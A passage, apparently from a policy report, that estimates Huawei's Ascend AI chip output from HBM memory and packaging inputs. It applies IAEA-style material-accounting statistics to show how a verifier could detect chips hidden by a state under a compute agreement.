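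Domestically made memory may not carry a useful number. The 2015 standard has maker codes only for Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron and reserves the others. Huawei plans to present an HBM design with twice the data-pin density of the memory that Samsung and SK Hynix now mass-produce, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026). A company that designs its own memory doesn't have to follow JEDEC's standard. An agreement should therefore explicitly require the register in both domestic and imported memory.

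### When every figure comes from the same state

Foreign memory and packaging suppliers give the verifier figures that the declaring state can't alter, but a state with domestic suppliers can write all the records itself.

Suppose a state under-reports its chips, and the memory records and the packaging records each have a 30% chance of exposing this. If independent companies keep the two sets, the chance that at least one exposes it is 51%. If one ministry prepares both, it can make them consistent before handing them over, so the second set adds very little evidence.

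Underreporting by domestic memory plants can hide more chips when those plants supply more of the state's memory. In the invented state above, if true output were 20% higher than the 4,000,000 stacks on record, the unreported stacks would be enough for 95,000 extra chips. If the plants had reported only 1,000,000 stacks, underreporting at the same rate would hide fewer than 24,000 chips.

A verifier could instead try to count the wafers used to make HBM, but this is difficult for the same reason as counting logic wafers. HBM begins as ordinary memory wafers, and the fabs that make them also supply memory for phones and computers. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest memory maker, earns 10% of the world's revenue from dynamic random-access memory, the broad category that includes HBM. It could move a small share of its wafers to undeclared HBM without obviously changing its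 total output.

The machines that stack the memory are more specific. A plant that starts 20 million stacks of eight dies a year has to make 160 million bonds. If each bond took 20 seconds, an invented figure, the work would keep about 101 bonding machines busy all year. Foreign toolmakers could report how many machines they had sold. But if the plant had bought 150, the verifier could conclude only that the plant might have started almost 30 million stacks, and would still have to guess how many worked. Toolmakers' records also become less useful once a state has stockpiled machines. AI Frontiers cites an analysis which found that CXMT has probably acquired enough equipment for its HBM production through 2026 or 2027.

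### China's memory in late 2026

For now, foreign companies still supply almost all the world's HBM. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of the revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to figures from Counterpoint Research that Popa quotes. (They add up to 101% because of rounding.)

Only 20 to 30% of the HBM3E that CXMT makes is usable, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters in October. Popa adds that CXMT has sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to begin limited production within two months. In tests, its memory performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3.

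Other reports suggest that production has already begun. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* describes CXMT's output as small, and Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* says mass production could follow in 2027. "Risk production" means making chips before the process is fully proven, so both reports probably refer to trial runs.

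Low yields limit China's output, but they also make it harder to verify. Suppose the memory plants in the invented state start 20 million stacks a year and the state reports a yield of 20%, which gives the 4 million stacks in the verifier's account. If the true yield is 30%, the state has another 2 million stacks, a 50% increase and enough for 237,500 chips. At SK Hynix, a ten-point rise from 70% to 80% would increase output by only 14%. A new plant's yield may also rise quickly during the year without any change in its machines or purchases that an outsider could see.

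The verifier would also need to know whether a reported yield refers to single dies or to finished stacks, because one bad layer can ruin a stack. If each of eight layers has a 98% chance of surviving the process, about 85% of the stacks work.

*The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) found that no Chinese maker was making HBM in volume in late November. If that is right, AI Frontiers' February guess that China would make 7 million stacks this year was probably much too high.

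Yet Huawei is already shipping AI chips with its own brand of HBM, and Downing notes that Huawei hasn't named the source. The memory might come from a Chinese plant that outsiders don't know about. *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026) repeats an allegation, which Huawei denies, that the company builds and runs memory fabs through a joint venture with the Shenzhen company SwaySure. The memory might instead be foreign stock that Huawei has repackaged or relabelled.

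Memory from a new plant counts as production in the memory balance, but relabelled stacks are already in the opening stock, so a verifier who also entered them as production would count them twice. If Huawei made a million stacks a year that the verifier didn't know about, the estimate would be too low by 118,750 chips a year, assuming eight stacks per chip and a 95% yield.

Huawei's own purchase records wouldn't be enough either. According to Stan, Huawei has told some customers to find their own HBM, so its records omit part of the memory in its chips. A declaration would therefore have to cover the whole country, not just the chipmakers.

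Yicai Global's *Huawei, CXMT Challenge South Korean Rivals in Advanced Memory Chip Research* reports that both companies will present their work at a chip-design conference in San Francisco in February 2027. That should make more technical information public, but a paper on the design won't reveal how many stacks Huawei has or who makes them. A teardown might at least identify the maker, because memory companies lay out their dies differently and a laboratory could compare the layers with known products.

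## A test on public data: estimates of Huawei's output from 2024 to 2026

Huawei doesn't publish how many Ascend AI chips it makes, and no outside verifier receives attestations from them. Analysts have therefore estimated the total, mostly from the logic dies and memory that the company could get. Their estimates show how well counting inputs works on its own.

Most of the estimates for 2024 and 2025 concern the Ascend 910B, which has one logic die and 64 GB of HBM, and the 910C, which has two dies and 128 GB. With the 16 GB stacks that Chinese firms had stockpiled, a 910B needs four stacks and a 910C needs eight.

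### Six figures for 2025

In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a congressional hearing that Huawei could make just 200,000 Ascend chips that year (Bloomberg Law, *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025*, 2025). Three months later, SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) forecast 805,000 and dismissed 200,000 as far too low. Epoch AI estimates 800,000.

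Kessler may not have counted the same thing as Patel and colleagues. He spoke of "production capacity", according to the fuller quotation in *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), which explains Epoch AI's sales data, suggests that he may have meant only chips made entirely in China. Taken literally, that would include very few chips, because China made hardly any HBM in 2025. Perhaps he meant chips with Chinese logic dies. Patel and colleagues counted all finished chips, including those with dies from TSMC.

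You and colleagues also cite estimates from the research firm Bernstein and from Bloomberg. A sixth figure, based on sales, comes from the market-research firm IDC, which counted about 812,000 Huawei chips shipped in China in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*.

| Source | Ascends in 2025 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Kessler | 200,000 or fewer | Capacity, possibly only for chips made in China |
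| Bloomberg | about 300,000 | 910Cs only |
| Bernstein | 700,000 | Half 910Bs, half 910Cs |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | About 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 152,000 910Bs and 653,000 910Cs |
| IDC | about 812,000 | Cards shipped in China |

The last three estimates agree almost perfectly, but two of them are nearly the same estimate. You et al. had no production data of their own for Huawei, so they compared other analysts' numbers and mostly followed SemiAnalysis on the 910C because it gave far more detail. Epoch AI still builds its Huawei totals from outside estimates, according to the later version of its method.

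IDC's figure is better support because it comes from sales data, but it isn't a production count. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* reports that IDC counted accelerator cards shipped in China. Some of those cards may contain chips that Huawei finished in 2024, and the count would leave out chips still in a warehouse at the end of 2025.

Even specialists have confused these numbers. In December 2025, McGuire wrote in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that 800,000 was double the highest public estimate, although SemiAnalysis had published an estimate of 805,000 in September. He gave SemiAnalysis's figure for 2025 as 200,000 to 300,000. That range is close to the firm's forecast for 2026, so he may have attached the forecast to the wrong year.

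China's 13 million foreign HBM stacks were enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs if packaging ruined none, and every figure in the table is below that. A verifier who knew only the memory supply therefore could not have rejected a declaration of either 200,000 or 805,000. To reject the lower number, it would have needed evidence from the finished chips, and the closest public evidence is IDC's shipment count.

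### Dies from Taiwan

Huawei also had a large stock of logic dies. Patel and colleagues report that it received more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in violation of US export controls. A letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025) mistakenly describes them as nearly three million chips. Each 910C uses two dies, so 2.9 million dies are enough for only 1.45 million 910Cs.

The letter also cites a teardown by the analysis firm TechInsights, which found that TSMC made the 910C's logic dies and Samsung and SK Hynix made its memory.

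By SemiAnalysis's figures, Huawei made about 1.3 million Ascends in 2024 and 2025 together. You et al. estimate that around 50,000 of the 2024 chips were 910Cs, so the two years' chips needed roughly 2 million working dies, or 2.5 million if packaging ruined a fifth of them. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, made some of the dies, but those from TSMC would have been enough for all the chips. In principle, then, Huawei could have finished 1.3 million chips in those two years while a verifier watching every fab in China saw no Ascend dies being made.

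### How much memory was left

The stock of memory matters even more for 2026, because analysts expected Huawei to run short of HBM before it ran short of dies. Epoch AI estimates what remained at the start of the year. It begins with the 13 million stacks, assumes that Huawei got 80% of them, and subtracts the memory that went into 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs in late 2024 and 2025. It also assumes that 80% of packages worked. Here is the calculation in stacks:

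| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's share | 13,000,000 × 0.8 | 10,400,000 stacks |
| In finished chips | 300,000 × 4 + 610,000 × 8 | 6,080,000 stacks |
| Used, including failed packages | 6,080,000 ÷ 0.8 | 7,600,000 stacks |
| Left for 2026 | 10,400,000 − 7,600,000 | 2,800,000 stacks |
| 910Cs these could supply | 2,800,000 × 0.8 ÷ 8 | 280,000 chips |

Neither of the 80% figures comes from Huawei. The answer changes a lot if either is wrong by ten percentage points:

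| Huawei's share of the stacks | 70% packaging yield | 80% packaging yield | 90% packaging yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 36,000 | 150,000 | 264,000 |
| 80% | 150,000 | 280,000 | 410,000 |
| 90% | 264,000 | 410,000 | 556,000 |

The range is wide because the remainder is a small difference between two large numbers. Huawei had almost nothing left if both assumptions are ten points too high, and it could make twice as many chips as Epoch AI estimates if both are ten points too low.

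The starting date is also uncertain. Epoch AI treats the 13 million stacks as a stockpile built in the last few months of 2024. Patel and colleagues describe them as everything China had procured, so chips made earlier in 2024 may already have used some. If all the chips SemiAnalysis estimates for both years used stacks from the 13 million, and Epoch AI's two assumptions hold, enough memory remained for only about 33,000 910Cs. That would fit SemiAnalysis's forecast that Huawei would run out of foreign HBM around the end of 2025.

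Epoch AI's estimate of output in 2026 is also partly circular, because it depends on output in 2025, which is one of the numbers in dispute. Each 910C that Huawei didn't make in 2025 leaves memory for another in 2026. If Huawei had made 200,000 910Cs in 2025 instead of 610,000, it would have had enough stacks left for 690,000 more.

Under an agreement, this would help the verifier. A state that declared the lower number would have to show about 6.9 million unused stacks, but if it had secretly made the higher number, it would have only 2.8 million. Analysts outside China can't ask to see the stacks, so they have to guess how many are left.

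### Two forecasts for 2026

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected China to make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They said this would be the limit if no more foreign memory arrived. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends this year.

The newer estimate includes the Ascend 950, which comes in two versions. The 950PR uses slower memory that is probably not HBM, and the 950DT uses four HBM stacks. Epoch AI assumes that this year's 950DTs have 24 GB in each stack, or 96 GB in total.

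| Forecast and memory source | Chips | Stacks per chip | Stacks in finished chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI: 950PR, non-HBM memory | 750,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Epoch AI: 910C, old stock and 2025 smuggling | 430,000 | 8 | 3,440,000 |
| Epoch AI: 950DT, Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 4 | 960,000 |
| Epoch AI: 950DT, newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 4 | 320,000 |
| Epoch AI: total | 1,500,000 | – | 4,720,000 |
| Patel and colleagues: 910C, Chinese HBM | 250,000–300,000 | 8 | 2,000,000–2,400,000 |

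Epoch AI's total is five to six times SemiAnalysis's when counted in chips, but only about twice as high when counted in memory stacks. For Chinese HBM alone, the two forecasts look close in chips, with 240,000 from Epoch AI and 250,000 to 300,000 from SemiAnalysis, but SemiAnalysis's figure is at least twice as large in stacks. The gap is smaller in gigabytes, at about 23 million against 32 million, because the newer stacks in Epoch AI's forecast hold more.

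The two forecasts also cover different buyers. SemiAnalysis's 2 million stacks are China's whole output. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM and all of the much smaller output of another firm, XMC. If packaging again ruins a fifth of the stacks, Epoch AI's 240,000 chips imply national production of about 1.6 million stacks. So the two analyses roughly agree on how much HBM China can make. Nearly all of the gap between their chip forecasts comes from the 950PR and from memory that China already had or smuggled in.

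A third forecast is based on a different input. According to the House Select Committee's letter, when the White House decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, it considered estimates that Huawei would have the capacity to make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. SemiAnalysis itself thought that China could make enough logic dies for more than 5 million 910Cs. A figure in the millions is therefore reasonable for dies, but without enough memory, most of them could not become 910Cs.

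### The chip that disappears from the memory count

Patel and colleagues had considered whether Huawei might switch to slower memory, but thought such chips would be unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei then designed a chip with slower memory, the 950PR, for prefill, the stage at which a model processes a user's prompt. Prefill needs a lot of arithmetic but less memory speed than writing the answer.

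Epoch AI infers that the 950PR doesn't use ordinary HBM. The chip has half the bandwidth of the 910C, and in what may be a picture of it, the memory seems to sit too far from the logic dies for HBM. Epoch AI thinks the memory resembles LPDDR, the low-power kind used in phones, and that CXMT could supply it.

If so, a memory count would miss half of Huawei's output this year. The 750,000 chips need 96 million GB, as much as 8 million phones with 12 GB each. A verifier would be unlikely to notice that much among all the memory that goes into phones. Counting packages might work better, because the plant still has to join two logic dies in each 950PR.

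The rule suggested earlier, to declare every package that contains HBM, would also be hard to apply to the 950PR. Huawei calls the memory in both versions of the chip its own type of HBM, according to TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026). The 950PR would therefore count if the parties accepted Huawei's label, but it might not if they went by the physical design. They could avoid this dispute by also listing particular logic dies and requiring the state to declare every package that contains one. The 950PR and 950DT share a logic die, so one entry would cover both.

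Epoch AI took the figure of 750,000 from Tom's Hardware, which reported it as Huawei's production target for the year and expected full-scale shipments only in the second half. This figure isn't based on a count of inputs either, so half of the 1.5 million depends on whether Huawei meets its plan.

### Smuggled memory

Nobody has published a count of smuggled stacks, so Epoch AI estimates the number from the monthly revenue reports of two distributors of Samsung memory that allegedly sold restricted HBM to China. It attributes their revenue above a normal level to smuggling, divides that revenue by a price of $15 per gigabyte to get the amount of memory, and assumes that 80% of it went to Huawei.

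It concludes that memory smuggled in 2025 went into that year's 910Cs. This saved enough of the old stock for about 150,000 more chips in 2026, raising the total from 280,000 to 430,000. The memory smuggled in 2026 is enough for another 80,000 chips, all 950DTs.

If packaging ruined a fifth of this memory too, these chips would correspond to about $450 million of extra revenue in 2025 and $180 million in 2026. The conversion depends heavily on the price of memory, which can be several times higher on the black market. If the distributors charged $45 per gigabyte instead of $15, the same revenue would have bought only a third as much memory, enough for about 77,000 chips instead of 230,000. But $15 could still be right if later middlemen took the extra money.

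Extra revenue may also have an innocent cause, such as rising prices for ordinary memory, and a smuggler who publishes no accounts would not appear in the estimate. Epoch AI calls its estimate highly speculative and says readers should treat it as a scenario.

### The timing of Chinese HBM

Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 Huawei chips with Chinese HBM depends on when CXMT's production began to grow. SemiAnalysis estimated that CXMT would start 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and 30,000 in 2026. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches 30,000 a month only at the end of 2026 and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. Without these two assumptions, the same wafer figures would give nearly a million chips, about four times as many.

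Even the lower number may be too high. In July, Counterpoint Research's MS Hwang said CXMT was aiming to produce HBM from the end of 2026 (Counterpoint Research, *CXMT's blockbuster debut in Shanghai sets stage for next test*, 2026). With a five-month delay, very little of that memory could be in chips Huawei finishes this year. That fits the lack of volume production Downing found in November.

Removing all 240,000 chips would lower Epoch AI's total to 1.26 million. But if Huawei's own brand of HBM comes from a less visible plant, the true number could be higher than CXMT's progress suggests. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in one data centre. That is half the 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, and Huawei said the chip would become available only in the last quarter.

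### How much the agreement is worth

Epoch AI notes that its figure of 1.5 million closely matches a Wall Street Journal report of what Huawei expects to ship in 2026. The match is weaker confirmation than an independent estimate would be, because half of Epoch AI's total is also a reported Huawei plan. If Huawei misses its target for the 950PR, both numbers will be too high. Much of the rest comes from SemiAnalysis, including the wafer estimates and apparently the 13 million stacks, so an error there would affect both firms' results.

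Other forecasts are lower. DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* expects Chinese companies to ship 2.123 million high-end AI chips in 2026 and gives Huawei more than half, or at least 1.06 million. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* recounts a 2025 Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and as many as 1.6 million dies across the Ascend line. Each 910C uses two dies, so the 910Cs alone would take 1.2 million of them, and the plan amounts to fewer than 1.5 million chips.

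Revenue offers a rough check that doesn't start from memory supply. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects $12 billion from AI chips this year. According to TrendForce, a 950PR card cost about 60,000 yuan at the start of 2026 and a 910C board about 90,000. At these prices and seven yuan to the dollar, Epoch AI's 750,000 950PRs and 430,000 910Cs would bring in just under $12 billion. The 320,000 950DTs would add $6.4 billion at the $20,000 each that Epoch AI assumes.

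Perhaps Huawei expected to sell few 950DTs before the end of the year. But the match could easily be a coincidence. Huawei may earn less than the market price of a card, and it may keep some chips for its own use. Prices have also risen since January, and by September Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $36,000) for a 950DT.

Huawei's recent statements don't establish its total output. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the company admitted at its annual conference in September that supply could not keep up with demand. Later that month its chairman, Eric Xu, said that Ascends now outsell Nvidia's chips in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). That comparison sets only a low minimum for Huawei's sales, because Nvidia, which shipped about 2.2 million cards in China in 2025, has sold very little there this year.

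Nobody has published an audited total for any of these years, so we can't tell whether SemiAnalysis or Kessler came closer for 2025, or how large an error a verifier should expect from this method. Historians could check the wartime tank estimates against surviving German records. Without comparable records for Huawei, several analysts could agree on a total that is wrong.

### Chips and computing power

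Huawei's output is also smaller relative to Nvidia's when measured in computing power instead of number of chips. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Ascends is about a quarter of the 5.9 million chips it expects from Nvidia this year. In computing power, the Ascends equal 880,000 H100s and the Nvidia chips 23 million, so Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's.

Huawei's own growth looks slower too. The number of chips rises by 88% between 2025 and 2026, but computing power rises by about 66%, from the 530,000 H100-equivalents that You et al. estimate for 2025. By this measure, a 950 has about half the computing power of an H100, while a 910C has about four-fifths. Huawei made the 950's logic dies much smaller, probably so that SMIC would produce fewer defective ones.

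Two similar estimates can look far apart if they use different units. In testimony published by the Hudson Institute in June 2026, a witness cited an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s this year. That range is far below 1.5 million chips, but a B300 is 6.75 times as fast as an Ascend 950 on 4-bit arithmetic, the least precise kind that the chips support. By that measure, the 1,070,000 Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's estimate are worth about 159,000 B300s, which is within the think tank's range.

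H100-equivalents are also flawed, because they ignore memory. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20s, worth only 224,000 H100-equivalents, although an H20 may be better than an H100 at running finished models. A 950PR and a 950DT also count the same, even though the 950DT's memory is 2.5 times as fast. A verifier would therefore need the number of each type of chip. It could convert those numbers into any measure of performance, but it couldn't recover them from a total in H100-equivalents.

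## Reconciling the counts and judging a discrepancy

The verifier now has three numbers: the declared total, the number of chips that have reported, and an estimate of how many chips the memory and packaging could have produced. They will not match exactly even if the state is honest, because the counts refer to different dates and the estimates are uncertain. Either problem can look like secret production.

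### Lining up the dates

A plant may mount a memory stack in November on a chip that passes its final test in January. If the verifier sorts everything by calendar year, it counts the stack in one year and the chip in the next. These mismatches cancel out while output is steady, because each year's chips include about as many stacks from the previous year as that year's stacks left for the next year's chips. If output is growing, more stacks are left for the next year than came from the previous one, and the state appears to have used too much memory for the number of chips it finished.

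Epoch AI assumes that a chip uses memory and packaging capacity about 8 weeks before it is sold (with ranges of 8 to 16 weeks for memory and 6 to 10 for packaging), and that the fab finishes its logic wafer about 10 weeks before the sale (8 to 14). Chinese chips may take much longer. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months from starting a wafer to packaging an Ascend chip, compared with about three months for a similar process at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). JP Morgan's figures include the wafer's time in the fab, which Epoch AI's 10 weeks exclude.

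If output grows by a fraction *g* each year and the lag is *L* years, the inputs used in a calendar year are enough for (1 + *g*)<sup>*L*</sup> times the chips finished in that year. For a state that finishes 1,000,000 chips and hides none, the verifier would see these false excesses:

| What the verifier counts | Lag | Output grows 50% a year | Output doubles each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and packaging | 8 weeks | 64,000 | 113,000 |
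| Finished logic wafers | 10 weeks | 81,000 | 143,000 |
| Wafer starts, at TSMC's speed | 3 months | 107,000 | 189,000 |
| Wafer starts, at SMIC's speed | 8 months | 310,000 | 587,000 |

If output is falling, the error goes the other way and can hide real chips. When output halves in a year, an eight-week lag makes the inputs look about 10% too small.

The verifier can correct for the lag by comparing the chips finished from January to December with the memory used in the 12 months to early November. But the verifier has to know how long the lag is. If it is actually 12 weeks and output is doubling, this correction still leaves a false excess of 55,000 chips.

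The state would do better to count half-finished packages in both its opening and closing stock. The false excess for memory and packaging is the growth in their number during the year, so counting them removes it. A plant that makes 1,000,000 chips a year and spends eight weeks on each has about 154,000 in progress at any time. Outsiders can only guess at this number. Even for Nvidia, which publishes its inventory, Epoch AI has to assume that 70% of the unfinished goods had reached packaging, and it considers anything from 55 to 82% possible.

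All the stocks must also refer to the same day. Nvidia's financial year-end inventory figures are for January 26, and Epoch AI accepts the mismatch with December 31 for simplicity. At 1,000,000 chips a year, output over those 26 days is about 71,000 chips.

Timing matters less over longer periods. Some of Epoch AI's simulations produced an impossible result, in which four designers used more CoWoS packaging than TSMC could supply. This happened in a meaningful share of simulations for the first quarter of 2025, but almost never for the year as a whole. A verifier could look at quarterly figures for early warnings, but should judge the state on annual ones.

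### How nuclear inspectors treat missing material

Nuclear inspectors have long had to decide whether a difference in the accounts means that something is missing. The IAEA closes the books on each part of a plant between one stocktaking and the next. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines material unaccounted for, or MUF, as the stock that the books show minus the stock that is physically there:

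MUF = opening stock + increases − decreases − closing stock

If a plant starts with 500 kg, receives 2,000 kg, ships 1,900 kg and then finds 590 kg, its MUF is 10 kg.

Whether 10 kg is alarming depends on the form of the material. Whole fuel assemblies can be counted, so their MUF should be zero, and any other result points to a problem such as a bookkeeping mistake. Powders and liquids have to be measured, and some material sticks in the pipes, so inspectors expect a difference even when nobody has taken anything. They combine all the measurement errors into a standard error for the balance, the typical size of the difference when nothing is missing.

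A chip cross-check involves both kinds of accounting. Attestation is like counting fuel assemblies. If 10,000 identities are missing, each belongs to a particular chip that the verifier can ask to see. Counting inputs is more like weighing powder. An excess of memory doesn't point to any particular chip, and the verifier has to consider whether its own errors could have caused it.

To answer that, the parties have to agree on some numbers. A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material with which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses, and is 8 kg for plutonium. The false-alarm probability is the chance that the test indicates a loss at a plant that has lost nothing. The IAEA generally sets it low, for example at 1%. The detection probability is the chance that the test detects a real diversion of a given size. The safeguards agreements did not specify these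 numbers. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group spent several years on the problem and identified four terms that needed numbers: significant quantities, timely detection, risk of detection and the probability of a false alarm.

The IAEA expects a standard error of 0.2% for a uranium enrichment plant, 0.3% for one that makes uranium fuel and 1% for one that separates plutonium from spent fuel. Scrap and waste stored separately are much harder to measure, with expected errors of 4% and 25%. Chip plants have a similar problem with failed dies and packages.

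At a plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a measurement uncertainty of 1% is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would then have only about a 6% chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg. This is one reason the IAEA also uses seals and cameras.

Baker found no case up to 2023 of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a plant under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards, although Iraq and Yugoslavia had planned to. Perhaps the accounting deterred states, or they found it easier to build secret plants.

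### A worked case

The invented state's memory supply was enough for 1,068,750 chips. It declares 1,000,000, of which 870,000 have reported. The state accounts for 120,000 of the 130,000 that have not reported: 75,000 are in warehouses, 30,000 are waiting for power, 5,000 failed before their first report, and 10,000 are at isolated military sites, which is within the agreed maximum. That leaves 10,000 declared chips unexplained.

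The input count exceeds the declaration by 68,750 chips. That count rests on a supply of 9,000,000 stacks and a packaging yield of 95%. Suppose the verifier thinks the stack figure has a standard error of 5% and the yield one of two percentage points, or 2.1% of its value. If the two errors are independent, they combine like this:

√(5%² + 2.1%²) ≈ 5.4%

The standard error is about 58,000 chips, so the excess is 1.2 standard errors. If the errors follow a normal distribution, an honest state would show an excess at least this large about 12% of the time. To keep the false-alarm rate at 5%, the verifier should raise an alarm only when the excess is above 1.64 standard errors, or 95,000 chips. For a 1% rate, the threshold is 135,000 chips.

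The 95% range for the number of hidden chips runs from zero to about 182,000, so the excess neither proves cheating nor rules it out.

Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* recommends using an odds ratio to show how hard such cases are to judge. The guilty explanation that fits best is that the state hid exactly 68,750 chips, which would make the observed result about twice as likely as if the state were honest. A verifier who had put the chance of cheating on that scale at 10% should now put it at 18%. That might justify asking more questions, but it's a poor basis for an accusation.

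The chance of an alarm depends on how many chips the state hides:

| Hidden chips | Chance of an alarm, 5% false-alarm rate | Chance of an alarm, 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7% | 2% |
| 50,000 | 22% | 7% |
| 100,000 | 53% | 27% |
| 150,000 | 83% | 60% |
| 191,000 | 95% | 83% |

A check with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 95% chance of detecting hidden chips if they number about 3.3 standard errors, which is 191,000 here. The alarm threshold is half that number. With 191,000 hidden chips, the expected excess is far enough above the threshold that error would bring the measured excess below it only 5% of the time.

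The table applies to hidden chips that carry eight memory stacks each, like the declared ones. If they carried four each, 100,000 hidden chips would use only as much memory as 50,000 chips with eight, and the chance of an alarm would fall from 53% to 22%.

A verifier that runs many tests must also expect more false alarms. If it tested memory and packaging separately every quarter at a 5% false-alarm rate, and the errors were independent, an honest state would have a 34% chance of setting off at least one alarm in a year.

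In this case, the verifier could learn more from the failed packages than from the statistics. If all 9,000,000 stacks went into packages, the state started 1,125,000 of them. At a yield of 95%, 56,250 would have failed. For the declaration to be true, the yield must have been 88.9%, with 125,000 failures. The state can settle the matter by showing about 125,000 failed packages. If it only writes down a lower yield, the claim is what the IAEA calls a MUF tuner, an unverified entry that lets the operator set the balance to any value it wants.

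### Where the error comes from

The two errors in this case don't matter equally. On its own, the error on memory supply is worth 53,000 chips and the error on yield 22,500. Because they combine as squares, removing the smaller one hardly helps:

| Error on memory supply | Error on yield | Standard error in chips | Hidden chips for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 points | 58,000 | 191,000 |
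| 5% | None | 53,000 | 176,000 |
| 2.5% | 2 points | 35,000 | 115,000 |
| 1% | 0.5 points | 12,000 | 40,000 |

The verifier should therefore work on the memory supply first, and turn to the yield once it has good supplier records.

To detect 10,000 hidden chips with the same reliability, the verifier would need a standard error of about 3,000 chips, or 0.3% of the total. The IAEA expects the same relative error at a uranium fuel plant, where the operator weighs the material and inspectors can check the scales.

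Outside estimates are far less precise. Epoch AI's and SemiAnalysis's counts of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers differ by 4 to 13%. For packaging, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 187,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, within 3% of JP Morgan's 192,000. But JP Morgan's figures for Google's chips are 19% higher than Epoch AI's for 2025 and 37% higher for 2024, perhaps because they include chips that Google's partner Broadcom made for other customers. All these estimates are for companies that publish accounts and don't try to hide their output, so the 5% in the worked case is optimistic unless memory makers open their sales records.

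The standard error grows with production, so the method works better on small producers. If a state declared 100,000 chips and the verifier's percentage errors were the same, the verifier could detect about 18,000 hidden chips with 95% probability.

### How many chips matter

The significant quantity of plutonium is set by roughly how much is needed to build a bomb. Chips have no comparable physical threshold, so the parties would have to choose a number based on what the agreement prohibits.

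One candidate threshold is 10,000 H100-equivalents, the size below which satellites might miss a data centre. If a state can hide fewer chips than that in an ordinary-looking building, the production count is one of the few ways left to detect them. Koopmanschap and Barten take this threshold from a single open-source analysis, in which a classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed four smaller ones. The largest of the four used 3.2 megawatts, so the true limit may be somewhat lower than 10,000, though deliberate concealment would raise it.

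A second candidate is 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would be much harder to hide. If each chip in the worked case equals one H100, the memory test has about an even chance of detecting 100,000 hidden chips in a year, but almost no chance of detecting 10,000.

The parties should set the quantity in computing power because chips differ so much. By Epoch AI's conversion, 10,000 H100-equivalents equal about 12,500 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs or 20,000 of its 950s. The parties should also agree to revise the quantity. Koopmanschap and Barten expect algorithmic progress to reduce the computing power that dangerous AI needs, so a number of chips that is harmless today may become dangerous later.

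Timing also matters. The IAEA bases its deadlines partly on how long a state would need to turn material into bomb parts, which it puts at one to three weeks for plutonium oxide. Chips need no such conversion, so a state can use them as soon as it installs them. If the verifier finishes reconciling a year's counts three months after the year ends, it might discover in April that a state started hiding chips 15 months earlier, which is a sizeable part of a chip's working life.

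### Small amounts, year after year

A careful state would hide few enough chips each year to pass for measurement error, rather than 191,000 in one year. The IAEA calls taking a significant quantity in small portions "protracted diversion". It uses "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for) for taking material without falsifying the records and relying on measurement uncertainty to hide the loss.

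Suppose the state hides 60,000 chips a year. An annual test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 27% chance of detecting them. Five such tests would give a 79% chance of at least one alarm, but an honest state would have a 23% chance of at least one false alarm. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, the verifier could require a larger discrepancy before raising an alarm, but the chance of detection over five years would then fall to 41%.

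Adding up the yearly differences gives a better chance of detection. The IAEA calls this sum cumulative MUF. After five years the state has hidden 300,000 chips. If the yearly errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the standard error of the sum grows only to about 130,000. A single test of the five-year sum then has a 75% chance of detecting the hidden chips.

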